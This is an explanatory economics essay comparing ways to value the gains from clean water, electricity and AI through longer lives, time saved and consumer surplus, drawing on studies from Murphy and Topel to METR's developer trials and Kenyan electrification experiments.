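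Cutler and Miller scaled down the value of a life-year for Americans of the past but inconsistently kept it at $100,000 for people in poor countries today. They estimated that preventing 1 percent of the world's diarrhea deaths would be worth $160 billion. They counted about 17,700 deaths, multiplied by three to include deaths from other diseases, and assumed 30 lost years for each. The method they used for 1915, with the elasticity applied correctly, would have given less than $5 billion if the people saved all had an eighth of American income.

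It is defensible to use either a lower value for lives saved a century ago or a single value for both periods. The lower value estimates what the people concerned would pay, which is useful to a city deciding whether to build a waterworks with its own money. A single value treats a year of life as equally important whoever lives it. This is the better choice for testing claims about what AI will do for humanity, because those claims are more about everyone's welfare than about what people would pay.

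### What longer lives were worth in the twentieth century

American life expectancy rose by about 30 years over the 20th century. Murphy and Topel estimate that this was worth more than $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000. For a newborn, the gain was worth nearly $2 million, with more than half of it coming by 1930 and over 80 percent by 1950. Clean water, better food, better hygiene and other public health measures spread during those early decades.

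Murphy and Topel suggest a way to check whether such figures are reasonable. A 30-year-old man in 2000 could expect to live 11.3 years longer than one in 1900. By their estimate, he should be about equally willing to accept or refuse $1 million to give up those years. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Life* gives Topel's simpler version, in which anyone who would not accept the health of 1900 in exchange for $1.2 million may consider the estimate too low. The test is useful because wage studies measure how much extra pay people want for taking tiny risks, which may be a poor guide to how much they would want for losing a decade of life.

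These figures use the incomes of 2000. Murphy and Topel also valued each decade's gains at the incomes of the time, including benefits to people not yet born. The table shows yearly averages per person in 2004 dollars.

| Decade | Output per person | Value of new gains in longevity |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | $6,011 | $4,987 |
| 1920–1930 | $7,703 | $5,513 |
| 1940–1950 | $13,592 | $12,314 |
| 1960–1970 | $20,343 | $2,381 |
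| 1990–2000 | $32,057 | $8,240 |

In most of the early decades, longer lives were worth nearly as much as everything the economy produced. Murphy and Topel assumed that the value of a life-year rises in proportion to income, an elasticity of 1, although their model implies an elasticity above 1.33. Using 1.33 would cut the estimated gain for 1900–1910 by more than 40 percent, but the gain would still be large compared with output.

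William Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion in *The Health of Nations* (2003). He found that longer lives contributed about as much to American living standards over the century as growth in all other goods and services. He also asked whether people would rather keep the improvements in health since 1950 or the improvements in living standards, a choice rather like Gordon's between plumbing and electronics. Murphy and Topel report that he valued the two about equally. AI could therefore match a large part of the century's economic growth through medicine alone, even if it did little for output.

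Murphy and Topel also estimated the value of future medical progress. A permanent 1 percent fall in American cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion to present and future generations, and a cure about $50 trillion. These values rise as people get richer and as fewer die of other causes. Reductions in mortality between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by about 18 percent, because someone who survives a heart attack at 55 may live long enough to benefit from a cancer drug at 70. Some of the value of a cancer cure found with AI would therefore come from earlier advances, including clean water.

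### Counting healthy years without money

Health agencies often avoid putting a price on life by comparing the cost of averting one disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). Kremer and colleagues estimate that treating water with chlorine in poor countries costs $28 to $72 per DALY averted, depending on whether the chlorine comes from dispensers at wells and other water points, devices that add it as water flows through a pipe, or free bottles of solution from maternal and child health services.

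That is far below the $500 per life-year in American cities, mainly because the American figure includes an entire water system. But other health programs may be cheaper still. PRB (2005), a demographic research organization, quoted the health economist Paul McNamara's range of $5 to $15 per life-year for malaria drugs, treated bed nets, rehydration kits and HIV education.

Nobody can yet give a reliable figure for most uses of AI, because trials have rarely measured a clear effect on health. The Kenyan clinic tool cost about 4 cents per patient to run. To match water treatment at $50 per DALY, it would have to avert one DALY for every 1,250 patients, ignoring the cost of staff and software. That sounds achievable, but the randomized trial could not show whether the tool helped patients.

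Cost per DALY measures value for money and can mislead about the size of the benefit. A cheap treatment for a rare disease may have a lower cost per DALY than a national sewer system and still do far less good. The total number of DALYs averted is more informative for comparing technologies. It gives a year of healthy life the same weight in Lagos as in Los Angeles, but it cannot include benefits such as cheaper goods or a shorter working day.

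### The Jones–Klenow measure

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined length of life with consumption, leisure and inequality in a single figure. They imagine someone who must live as a random member of a society without knowing which one. The measure, *λ*, is the share of American consumption that would leave this person equally well off in the United States and in another country. In a simplified form,

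ln *λ* = ln(*c*/*c*₀) + (*v* − *v*₀) − ½(*σ*² − *σ*₀²) + *u* × (*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀

Here *c* is average consumption, *v* the value of leisure, *σ* the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption and *e* life expectancy. The subscript 0 marks the American figures. Inequality lowers welfare because the imagined person might turn out to be poor. The last term multiplies the proportional difference in life expectancy by *u*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A *u* of about 5 for the United States fits common estimates of the value of a statistical life.

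France in 2005 shows how the terms combine. Its output per person was 67 percent of the American level, and its consumption per person was 60 percent.

| | United States | France | Contribution to ln *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 100 | 60 | −0.51 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +0.10 |
| Standard deviation of log consumption | 0.54 | 0.42 | +0.06 |
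| Life expectancy | 77 | 80 | +0.18 |
| Total | | | −0.17 |

A total of −0.17 gives a *λ* of 84 percent. Jones and Klenow's fuller calculation, which uses household surveys and death rates at each age, gives 92 percent. Either way, most of the apparent gap between France and the United States disappears once the calculation includes France's longer lives, shorter working hours and lower inequality.

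The same formula can compare clean water with a cure for cancer. Suppose clean water added six years, the crude estimate based on Cutler and Miller's revised share, to a life expectancy of 47. At a fifth of the consumption of 2003, *u* falls to 5 + ln(1/5), or about 3.4. The gain in ln *λ* is then 3.4 × 6/47, or 0.43, equivalent to a rise of about 54 percent in consumption. A cancer cure today would add 2.5 years to 78.5. With *u* at about 5.3, this gain is equivalent to a rise of about 18 percent in consumption.

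By this calculation, clean water is therefore three times as valuable as the cancer cure, even though each year of life has a lower weight for the poorer population. But if the estimate from the 25-city study is right, clean water added only about half a year of life, worth roughly 4 percent of consumption, and the cancer cure would be worth far more. The formula implies an income elasticity of 1 + 1/*u*, or about 1.2 to 1.3 here, so it lowers the value of poorer people's lives by less than Costa and Kahn's range does.

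The measure would miss several of the gains people expect from AI. It counts consumption at market prices, so a free chatbot would add almost nothing, however useful. It counts deaths but not illness, so it would leave out relief from depression or the benefit of a drug that clears psoriasis. It counts hours of leisure, but not how enjoyable they are or whether AI makes the remaining work less tedious.

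The welfare measure *λ* is also slow to reflect discoveries. In *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016), Jones and Klenow explain that it uses a single year's data and holds death rates at each age fixed. A drug that AI discovers in 2027 would therefore raise *λ* only after it reached patients and fewer of them died. For the same reason, *λ* would not reflect a growing risk of human extinction, which Jones has weighed against economic growth in separate work.

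## Valuing the time saved

Clean water and electricity freed people from hours of carrying, scrubbing and tending fires, and many workers now report that AI saves them time too. To value such a gain, an assessor counts the hours and multiplies them by a price:

value of time saved = (hours saved − hours added) × value of an hour

Hours saved are the hours that existing tasks no longer take. Hours added come from higher standards, such as washing shirts more often, and from new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot has written.

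### What an hour is worth

Economists often start by valuing an hour saved at the full wage. A person who can choose their working hours will keep working until another hour's pay is worth no more to them than an hour of free time. At that point, their after-tax wage equals the value of a free hour. But many people cannot choose their hours, and someone who cannot find a job may value a free hour at much less than the going wage. Wages also reflect any unfairness in the labor market. American women earned about half as much as men in 1890 (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, *Engines of Liberation*, 2005), so pricing everyone's time at their own wage would value an hour of a wife's work at about half as much as an hour of her husband's.

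Transport planners usually value time saved on personal trips at a fraction of the wage, often about half. When travelers choose between a slow, cheap route and a fast, expensive one, most are willing to pay less than an hour's wage to save an hour.

An assessor can also look at what people pay to save time on the task, for example by hiring a laundress or installing a tap. These figures come from people's own choices, but the purchase usually brings other benefits too, and poor people may pay little only because they have little to spend.

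### Electric appliances and housework

In 1890 fewer than a quarter of American houses had running water, and the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and 7 tons of coal around the home each year. Greenwood and colleagues describe a test from 1945–46 in which a federal agency that promoted rural electrification timed farm wives doing laundry. One of them, Mrs. Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load without electricity and 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and piped hot water, she needed 41 minutes for the washing and 1 hour 45 minutes for the ironing. Her total time fell by 71 percent, and the distance she walked fell from more than a mile to 665 feet. She already had a gas-powered washing machine, so the saving would have been larger if she had started with a scrubboard. Part of the saving also came from running water rather than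 electricity.

The average household seems to have cut its time on cooking, laundry and cleaning from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, according to figures that Greenwood and colleagues take from the economic historian Stanley Lebergott. If appliances caused the whole decline, they freed 40 hours a week, as many as a full-time job takes.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology. Time studies from the early twentieth century found that American housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week at home. Housewives in 1980 still worked that much, unless they had full-time jobs, when they worked about 35 hours at home. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, although many families had bought washing machines in between.

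Cowan explains this partly by rising standards. People changed their clothes and sheets more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Carpets that families had once beaten twice a year now needed vacuuming every week. Housewives also took over work that other people had done. The number of servants per 1,000 households fell from about 91 in 1910 to 58 in 1920, and electric washers put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. A machine could therefore reduce the total time spent on a household's chores but add to the housewife's hours if she took over a servant's work.

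Lebergott and Cowan partly measured different things. His figures cover cooking, laundry and cleaning, while hers include shopping and driving, which took less than two hours a week in the 1920s and about a full working day by 1974. Some of the decline in housework also came from wives who took jobs and had less time for it, and that part can't all be credited to appliances. Even so, 18 hours looks too low. A footnote in Greenwood and colleagues' own paper gives 20.2 hours for wives with jobs in 1976 and 34.0 for those without.

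The economist Valerie Ramey later re-estimated housework hours for the whole century. She found that women of prime working age did only about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men did about 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over the whole population, housework time rose slightly. Her figures are a better guide to total hours than Lebergott's because they cover more kinds of housework and more of the people who do it.

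Appliances could have been valuable even if hours fell only slightly. Mrs. Verett could have kept washing 38 pounds a week and saved 6 hours. A woman who chose to wash twice as much presumably thought the extra clean clothes were worth the time. Subtracting the added hours without counting the clean clothes therefore understates her gain. But if she washed more only because her neighbors did, the extra laundry may have been worth little to her. Counting hours also leaves out effort, since an hour of loading a machine is much easier than an hour at a scrubboard.

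Some of the time that women saved went into paid work. In Greenwood and colleagues' economic model, better household technology alone accounts for 28 points of a 51-point rise in the percentage of married women with jobs. Cowan thinks that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines let them do the housework as well without ruining their health. Both explanations attribute some of women's earnings to appliances, but an assessor who already values the saved hours at the wage should not add those earnings, because that would count the same hours twice.

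### A tap at home in Tangier

A randomized experiment in Morocco measured the time saved by piped water separately from its effect on health. *Happiness on Tap* (Devoto, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied 845 low-income households in Tangier without their own water connection. Most used free public taps, and others got water from a neighbor. The local utility offered them interest-free loans for a connection, which cost between $540 and $1,340. The researchers picked 434 households at random, told them about the loans and helped with the paperwork. Six months later, 69 percent of those households had a connection, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

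Families that used a public tap had been spending about 7 hours a week fetching water in containers. A connection cut the time spent fetching water to almost nothing, saving the average household that got one about 4.3 hours a week. That average includes families who already had a hose or pipe from a neighbor's tap and so had less time to save.

The connections did not make children noticeably healthier, probably because the public taps already supplied clean water. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of diarrhea, but not a modest effect. Five months after getting a connection, adults were no more likely to have paid work, household income had not measurably risen, and children's school attendance had not changed. The families spent the time they saved on leisure, including watching television and seeing relatives and friends.

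People who received help were also more likely to say that their life was better than a year earlier. In the group that received no help, 24 percent said so, and the share was 27 percentage points higher in the group that received it. Quarrels over water had been common before the program and practically disappeared among households that got a connection. Reports of sadness and worry did not clearly change, so the evidence for greater happiness comes mainly from people's overall judgments of their lives.

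The loans also show what the families would pay for the time. Among households that got a connection, water bills rose by about 114 dirhams a month, and loan payments added another 105. They saved about 18.5 hours a month, so

price per hour saved = (114 + 105) / 18.5 ≈ 12 dirhams

The minimum wage was 9.6 dirhams an hour, and most people in these families had only casual work or none. Devoto and colleagues conclude that the families were paying for more than time. The families were probably also paying for fewer quarrels, and part of their higher bill was for extra water for washing and cleaning. Once a family had repaid its loan, the price fell to about 6 dirhams per hour saved.

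An assessor who looked only at disease and income would have found no benefit from these taps. Multiplying the hours saved by wages would have come much closer to what people were willing to pay. The time saved could be greater in the countryside. Devoto and colleagues cite an estimate that households in rural western Kenya make about seven trips a day for water, each a 20-minute walk, or 16 hours a week.

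### How much time workers say AI saves

Since 2024, economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly asked American workers how much time generative AI saves them. Anyone who used it for work in the previous week estimates how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the results as a share of all work hours, counting nonusers as zero. The share rose from 1.4 percent at the end of 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. In business and financial occupations, the share was 3.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED.

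Most of the increase since 2024 seems to come from a growing number of users. In November 2024, users saved 5.4 percent of their hours, according to a post by the three economists that jsr6720 quotes in *AI Across all disciplines*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week. Dividing 2.2 percent by that share gives a saving of about 5.5 percent per user, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. It is surprising that this figure hardly changed, given how much AI improved over the period. The survey may have missed some of the growth because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so it can't distinguish a saving of 5 hours from one of 25. Newer users may also save less time than the enthusiasts who started early.

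Other survey results are similar. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 25 percent of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour, 31 percent said one to two hours, 15 percent said three to four, and another 15 percent said more.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as software development, and linked their answers to official payroll records. Users reported saving an average of 3 percent of their time. But the researchers found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. A later version covers the two years after ChatGPT's launch and rules out effects larger than 2 percent, even for workers who reported large gains.

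The reported savings could still be real, because payroll records do not show whether someone produces more, takes longer breaks or does the same work with less strain. Some of the time went into new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports that about 8 percent of Danish chatbot users had taken on new tasks, and 17 percent had in firms that actively promoted chatbots. The payroll records also end in 2024, before many workers had agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out programming tasks on their own.

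### What the clock shows

Experiments that time people at work often find larger savings than the surveys do, because each covers a task that suits AI. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes several. In one, college-educated professionals finished writing assignments about 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and their work was 18 percent better. Another covered 7,137 employees of 66 firms during ordinary work. People who used the AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but no less time in meetings, which they could not shorten by themselves.

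The survey figures are consistent with large savings on a small part of the job. The FRED Blog reports that workers used AI for 6.3 percent of their work hours. If that work would have taken another 2.2 percent of their hours without AI, AI cut the time it required by about a quarter. Similarly, Mrs. Verett's laundry took 71 percent less time, but total housework fell far less for most American women.

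The best-known evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Rinehart notes that experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 38 to 39 percent.

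METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers had declined to take part or withheld certain tasks to avoid working without AI. The first trial is therefore poor evidence that AI still slows programmers down, though it still gives good reason to think that people can misjudge whether AI is helping them.

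Surveys are open to the same mistake, because they ask people to imagine how a week of work would have gone without AI. Workers may overestimate the time saved by forgetting the half hour they spent correcting an AI draft, or underestimate it by not noticing that an answer took seconds to find. It would be wrong to apply METR's 39-minute error to every office worker, since the developers were experts in familiar code and had more to lose from a tool's mistakes. A better check would be to time people in experiments across many occupations and also ask them how much time they had saved.

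Some of the hours that AI adds come after the task is finished. Imas describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, and scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. If the engineers who used AI have to relearn the material before they can fix a fault, a test that times only the first task will overstate the time saved.

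### Why the method can mislead for AI

The families in Tangier could decide how to use the time they saved, but an employee often cannot. If AI saves an accountant two hours on a report, her employer may give her another one, and the benefit goes to the employer or its customers. If the firm needs fewer accountants as a result, she may lose her job. Each of these outcomes adds the same two hours to the total time saved.

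AI can also move work from one person to another, as appliances did when housewives took over the work of servants. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20 percent of employed adults said that AI now did at least one task they had previously handed to a coworker or contractor. A manager who used to send documents to a translator may now spend ten minutes checking a machine translation. Her working time rises, while the translator loses several hours of paid work. To count the time saved, an assessor would have to ask both of them.

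Valuing saved hours at the wage creates another problem if AI lowers wages. Suppose AI saves a translator 2 hours a week when she earns $40 an hour, a gain of $80. A better model later saves her 6 hours a week but lowers her pay to $10 an hour. The calculated gain falls to $60, even though AI saves her three times as much time. Electricity had the opposite distortion because the real income of American women in full-time jobs grew about fivefold between 1890 and 1970, which raises the value of later hours as well as later life-years. An assessor can avoid this by using the wage from before the technology arrived, or by reporting the hours alongside the money.

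The method works worst when people enjoy the time they spend. Someone who talks with a chatbot about history for two hours a week has saved no time, and subtracting those hours from the benefits would make a popular pastime look like a burden. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow solved a similar problem for the internet in 2006. Americans spent about 0.2 percent of their budgets on internet access but about 10 percent of their leisure time online. They therefore treated time as the main thing people give up to use the internet. The wage approximates the value of whatever else a person could have done with an hour spent online.

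People with higher wages face a higher price for each hour. By measuring how much less time they spent online outside work, Goolsbee and Klenow could estimate how demand responds to that price. This response is the elasticity *ε*, the percentage fall in hours when the price rises by 1 percent. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, then

consumer surplus = value of time spent / (2 × *ε*)

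If the history enthusiast values an hour at $20, the two hours are worth $40. With an elasticity of 1.5, the surplus is $40 / 3, or about $13 a week. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated that the internet was worth about 2 percent of full income, which includes the value of free time as well as money. That came to several thousand dollars per user, roughly ten times what a calculation based on spending alone would give.

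This approach suits chatbots that people use for company or entertainment. It would undervalue a chatbot that takes one minute to warn someone about a dangerous combination of medicines, and overvalue one that people use for hours out of habit and later regret. Its estimates also depend heavily on the elasticity and the shape of demand, and an assessor would need new estimates of both for chatbots.

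### A household in 1930 and an office worker in 2026

The two cases below show the whole calculation. The household lives on $1,500 a year and gets equipment as good as Mrs. Verett's. To the nearest half hour, this cuts the time for a week's laundry from 8.5 hours to 2.5. The family then starts washing twice as much, which adds 2.5 hours. The wife could earn 30 cents an hour, half her husband's wage.

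The office worker lives alone, earns $45 an hour for a 40-hour week and saves 2.2 hours a week with AI, about the average for users in the American survey. She spends half an hour of the saved time on new tasks, such as keeping records of her AI use. The wages, incomes and added hours are invented, and the values don't subtract the cost of machines, power and software.

| | Household, 1930 | Office worker, 2026 |
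|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per week | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Hours added per week | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Net hours saved per week | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Value of an hour | $0.30 | $45 |
| Value per year | $55 | $3,980 |
| Share of yearly income | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Share with an hour valued at half the wage | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Share without subtracting the added hours | 6.2% | 5.5% |

The office worker gains more as a share of income, but the household would gain more if the assessor ignored the added hours. That would be reasonable if the family wanted the extra clean clothes. The household would also gain more, at 7.3 percent, if the assessor valued the wife's time at her husband's wage.

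The comparison favors AI in one respect, because it sets everything AI does for the office worker at work against what electricity did for a single chore, laundry. It leaves out electric light, refrigeration and every other household use of electricity, as well as anything the worker does with AI at home. The laundry saving is probably too high for 1930, though, because few homes then had equipment as good as Mrs. Verett's.

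The household certainly kept its 3.5 hours, but the office worker benefits from her 1.7 hours only if she can go home earlier, work at an easier pace or earn more. If her employer fills the time with extra work, the employer and its customers receive the $3,980, or whatever that work is worth to them, which may be nothing.

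## Estimating the consumer surplus from electricity and clean water

The time a household saves on laundry is only part of what it gets from electricity. Consumer surplus covers all the benefits, because a family deciding what power is worth to it will consider the lights, the refrigerator and the radio along with the washing machine. But most of what people would be willing to pay is never recorded. A household that buys 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 15 cents each reveals only that the last one is worth about 15 cents. The first few, which keep the lights on and the food cold, might be worth a hundred times as much.

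Electricity and clean water are useful for testing techniques that estimate consumer surplus, because hardly anyone doubts that both were worth having. If a technique yields an estimate of almost no surplus for either, an assessor should find out why before applying it to AI.

### The price of light

Official price indexes track the prices of things people buy, such as candles, gas and electricity. William Nordhaus wanted to measure the price of light itself. Using wood fires, oil lamps and light meters, he measured how many lumen-hours each fuel gave. A candle gives off 13 lumens, or 13 lumen-hours every hour. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports that 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood would yield 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in less than an hour.

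The price of light depends on the lamp as well as the fuel:

price of light = price of fuel / light per unit of fuel

A typical gas lamp of the late 1820s gave 130 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of gas, and an improved lamp of 1916 gave 870. If the price of gas had stayed the same, light would have become 85 percent cheaper, but an index of gas prices would have shown no change. A price index that tracks each fuel separately also misses what a family saves by switching from gas to electricity. The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* (2016) reports Nordhaus's finding that the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 when calculated the conventional way, but fell more than a hundredfold per lumen-hour.

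Spending, like the index, is a poor guide to consumer surplus. In the United Kingdom, according to Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services*, the price of light in 2000 was less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level, and each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore only about doubled, while output per person rose 15-fold. Someone who looked only at household budgets would conclude that light had become much less important.

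Part of the fall in the price of light came from cheaper gaslight rather than electricity. In 2000 prices, a million lumen-hours of gaslight, roughly what a 100-watt bulb gives in a month, cost £2,700 in 1830 and £40 in 1920. Modern electric lamps provide the same light for less than £1. Electric light therefore competed with gaslight that had already become nearly 70 times cheaper.

### Two centuries of surplus from lighting

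The price of light shows how much cheaper it became, but not what people would have paid for it. Fouquet, in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, found a way to estimate that from history. The British of 1830 used very little light and paid a great deal for it, so the price they paid shows what a small amount was worth to them. Fouquet carries this value forward, raising it as incomes grow, to estimate what the same small amount would be worth to richer people in later years:

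value next year = value this year × (1 + income elasticity × growth of income)

If the income elasticity is 3 and incomes grow by 1 percent, the value rises by 3 percent. Fouquet repeats this calculation for the larger amounts that people bought in later decades. The results give a demand curve for each year, and the consumer surplus is the area between that curve and the price.

By this method, the surplus from lighting was worth 1 percent of British output in 1800, when people used candles, and 10 percent in 1900, when many had gas. It reached 13 percent with electric light in 1950 but had fallen by 2010, because people who already have all the light they want gain little from more of it, even as their incomes rise.

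These figures compare having light with having none. The rise from 10 to 13 percent is more relevant for comparing electric light with gaslight, though rising incomes may account for some of it. Electric light may therefore have added a benefit worth only a few percent of income to what gas already provided. This estimate leaves out refrigerators, washing machines and all other uses of electricity besides lighting.

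Fouquet also found that most of the surplus comes from the first small amount people use. For transport, the first 10 percent of the distance people travel accounts for 80 percent of the surplus, and the ratios for lighting and heating are similar. A service people use only a little can therefore be worth a lot to them.

To carry values forward, Fouquet uses data on how much more light people bought as they became richer, and assumes that the amount they would pay for a fixed quantity rose about as fast. This assumption is a weak point because the two can differ if other goods are a poor substitute for light. He asks readers to rely on the trends rather than the figure for any one year.

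### Why a new good can seem infinitely valuable

Fouquet could use two centuries of prices, but most new goods have a much shorter record. Economists then often rely on a utility function, a formula that scores how well off someone is from what they consume. A common formula for the score from an amount *n* of one good is

*V*(*n*) = *n*^(1 − *σ*) / (1 − *σ*)

where *σ* sets how quickly extra units lose value. If *σ* is 2, the score is −1/*n*. Someone with one unit scores −1, someone with a tenth of a unit scores −10, and someone with none scores minus infinity. The formula therefore makes every new good infinitely valuable, whether it is electricity or a new flavor of breakfast cereal.

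Choosing a *σ* below 1 makes the loss finite, but it still implies that the first small amount of the good is so valuable that people would buy some at any price. That can't be right for computers, which hardly any household bought in the 1960s.

Greenwood and Kopecky (2007), in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, solve both problems by adding a small constant, *ν*:

*V*(*n*) = (*n* + *ν*)^(1 − *σ*) / (1 − *σ*)

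The constant acts like a tiny free supply of the good for everyone. With *σ* at 2 and *ν* at 0.01, someone who buys none gets a utility of −100 from the good, which is low but finite. The constant also creates a price above which a household buys nothing. That price is higher for richer households, so they buy first as the good gets cheaper, as happened with computers.

Greenwood and Kopecky fitted the model to American spending on computers from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, to 2004. Over that period, the price of a computer of given quality fell about 25 percent a year. They chose *ν* so that the model's households buy no computers in 1977. Computers were only 0.6 percent of consumer spending in 2004, but the estimated welfare gain was 2.1 to 2.2 percent, or about 3.3 percent in a more flexible version of the model. For comparison, they cite estimates of about 0.03 percent for the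 minivan and about 15 percent for tea and sugar by 1850.

The choice of formula can change the estimate more than tenfold. When Goolsbee and Klenow valued the internet by the time people spent on it, their utility function implied a gain of 26.8 percent, because it placed a very high value on the first minutes online. They preferred the estimate of about 2 percent that came from assuming a linear demand curve.

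### Ninety-two percent of consumption

Greenwood and Kopecky applied the same model to household electricity and found a compensating variation of 92 percent of consumption in 2006. This means an American household with electricity could lose 92 percent of its spending and be no worse off than if it had all its money but no electricity.

They also tried two simpler methods. The first, from the economist Jerry Hausman, assumes a linear demand curve. Goolsbee and Klenow did the same for the internet, but they used time spent instead of money. Electricity took 1.6 percent of spending in 2006. With a price elasticity of 0.39, the surplus is 1.6 / (2 × 0.39), or about 2 percent of spending. The second method uses a Törnqvist index, which weights a price change by the average of the good's share of spending before and after. The table gives the results of all three methods as a percentage of consumption.

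| Method | Personal computers, 2004 | Electricity, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight demand line | 0.16% | 2%, or 8% with extreme assumptions |
| Törnqvist price index | 2.0% | 23% |
| Greenwood and Kopecky's model | 2.2% | 92% |

The index and the full model give nearly the same estimate for computers, but for electricity the highest estimate is 46 times the lowest. The straight-line demand curve gives the lowest figure because it assumes that the first kilowatt-hours are worth only a little more than the last, which is hard to believe when electricity runs the lights and the refrigerator. Hausman presents the straight-line result as a lower bound.

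The model gives such a high figure because it treats electricity and other goods as strong complements. People get little from electricity alone, and appliances are much less useful without power. The 92 percent therefore includes most of the value of computers and other household goods that run on electricity. Adding the gain from computers to it would count some benefits twice.

The model also implies that no equivalent variation exists, so no amount of extra income would make up for having no electricity. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a household's welfare is

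welfare = −1/*c* − *d*

where *c* is its consumption compared with today's, and *d* is 0 with electricity and 3 without. With power, welfare is −1. Without power, it is −4 at today's consumption, −3.5 if consumption doubles and −3.1 if it rises tenfold. It can never rise above −3, however rich the household becomes, so no payment can bring it back to −1. The compensating variation does exist. A household with power that loses 75 percent of its consumption has a welfare of −4, the same as a household with everything but power.

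Greenwood and Kopecky find it intuitive that no amount of money could compensate people for losing electricity, because the goods of 1881 might never give them as much satisfaction. But this result follows from the shape of the formula, and they did not test it by asking anyone. Some people would probably agree to live without electricity for a billion dollars a year, since they could hire servants to do the appliances' work.

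There are other reasons to doubt the 92 percent. The electricity data begin in 1929, when Americans already spent 0.8 percent of their budgets on power, half the 2006 share. The model fits the observed years well, but most of the surplus lies in the unobserved range where households use almost no electricity. The Törnqvist result implies that the model's household would stop buying electricity only at trillions of times the actual price. Fouquet warns that this approach needs careful calibration to avoid spurious results.

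If the figure were right, AI could never be worth even 10 percent more than electricity by this measure, because compensating variation cannot exceed 100 percent.

### What Kenyan villagers would pay for a connection

A direct way to find out what people will pay is to offer them electricity at different prices. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) did this in 150 communities in western Kenya. Each community already had a transformer, but about 95 percent of the households near it had no connection. A connection usually cost $398, and income per person in most rural households was below $1,000 a year.

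The researchers left the price unchanged in half of the communities and randomly assigned the rest to one of three discounts. Households had eight weeks to accept the offer. About 1 percent connected at the full price, 7 percent at $284, 24 percent at $171, and nearly all when the connection was free. Kenya's energy ministry had expected much higher demand at $171, the price it planned to charge in a national program.

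Lee and colleagues estimated from these choices that connecting everyone in an average community of about 85 households would be worth $12,421 to the residents, or $147 per household. Building the lines would cost $62,618, or $739 per household, excluding the transformers, which were already in place. To justify the program, each household would need to gain another $593 in benefits it had not considered when deciding whether to pay.

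The researchers then looked for such benefits by surveying households about 16 and 32 months after connection. They found no clear change in possessions, consumption, health or children's test scores. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations on economic outcomes and 0.01 on other outcomes, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with connections did report being more satisfied with their lives. Lee and colleagues suggest that some may have been trying to please the interviewer, or may have enjoyed a rise in status that would fade as their neighbors connected too. Electricity may also have improved their lives in ways the other questions missed, as piped water seems to have done in Tangier.

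The researchers also estimated the surplus from the electricity that newly connected families used, which was only about 11 kilowatt-hours a month. They assumed a linear demand curve and added up the surplus over the life of a connection, discounting later years. For a family that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a month, the total is $98 to $293, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. The lower end is close to the result of the price experiment.

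Under this method, the surplus is proportional to electricity use. The average household in Nairobi uses 190 kilowatt-hours a month, 19 times as much, so its surplus would be $1,857 to $5,572, well above the cost of a connection. Connecting a household can therefore be an excellent investment in a city even when it is a poor one in a village.

### Why electricity seems worth so much more in America

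A one-time value of $147 is worth about $22 a year at the 15 percent interest rate that Lee and colleagues use. For a family of five living on $2,500 a year, that is less than 1 percent of income, compared with the 92 percent of consumption that Greenwood and Kopecky found for Americans. The Kenyan families' much lower incomes can't fully explain the difference, because both figures are already shares of what people have to spend.

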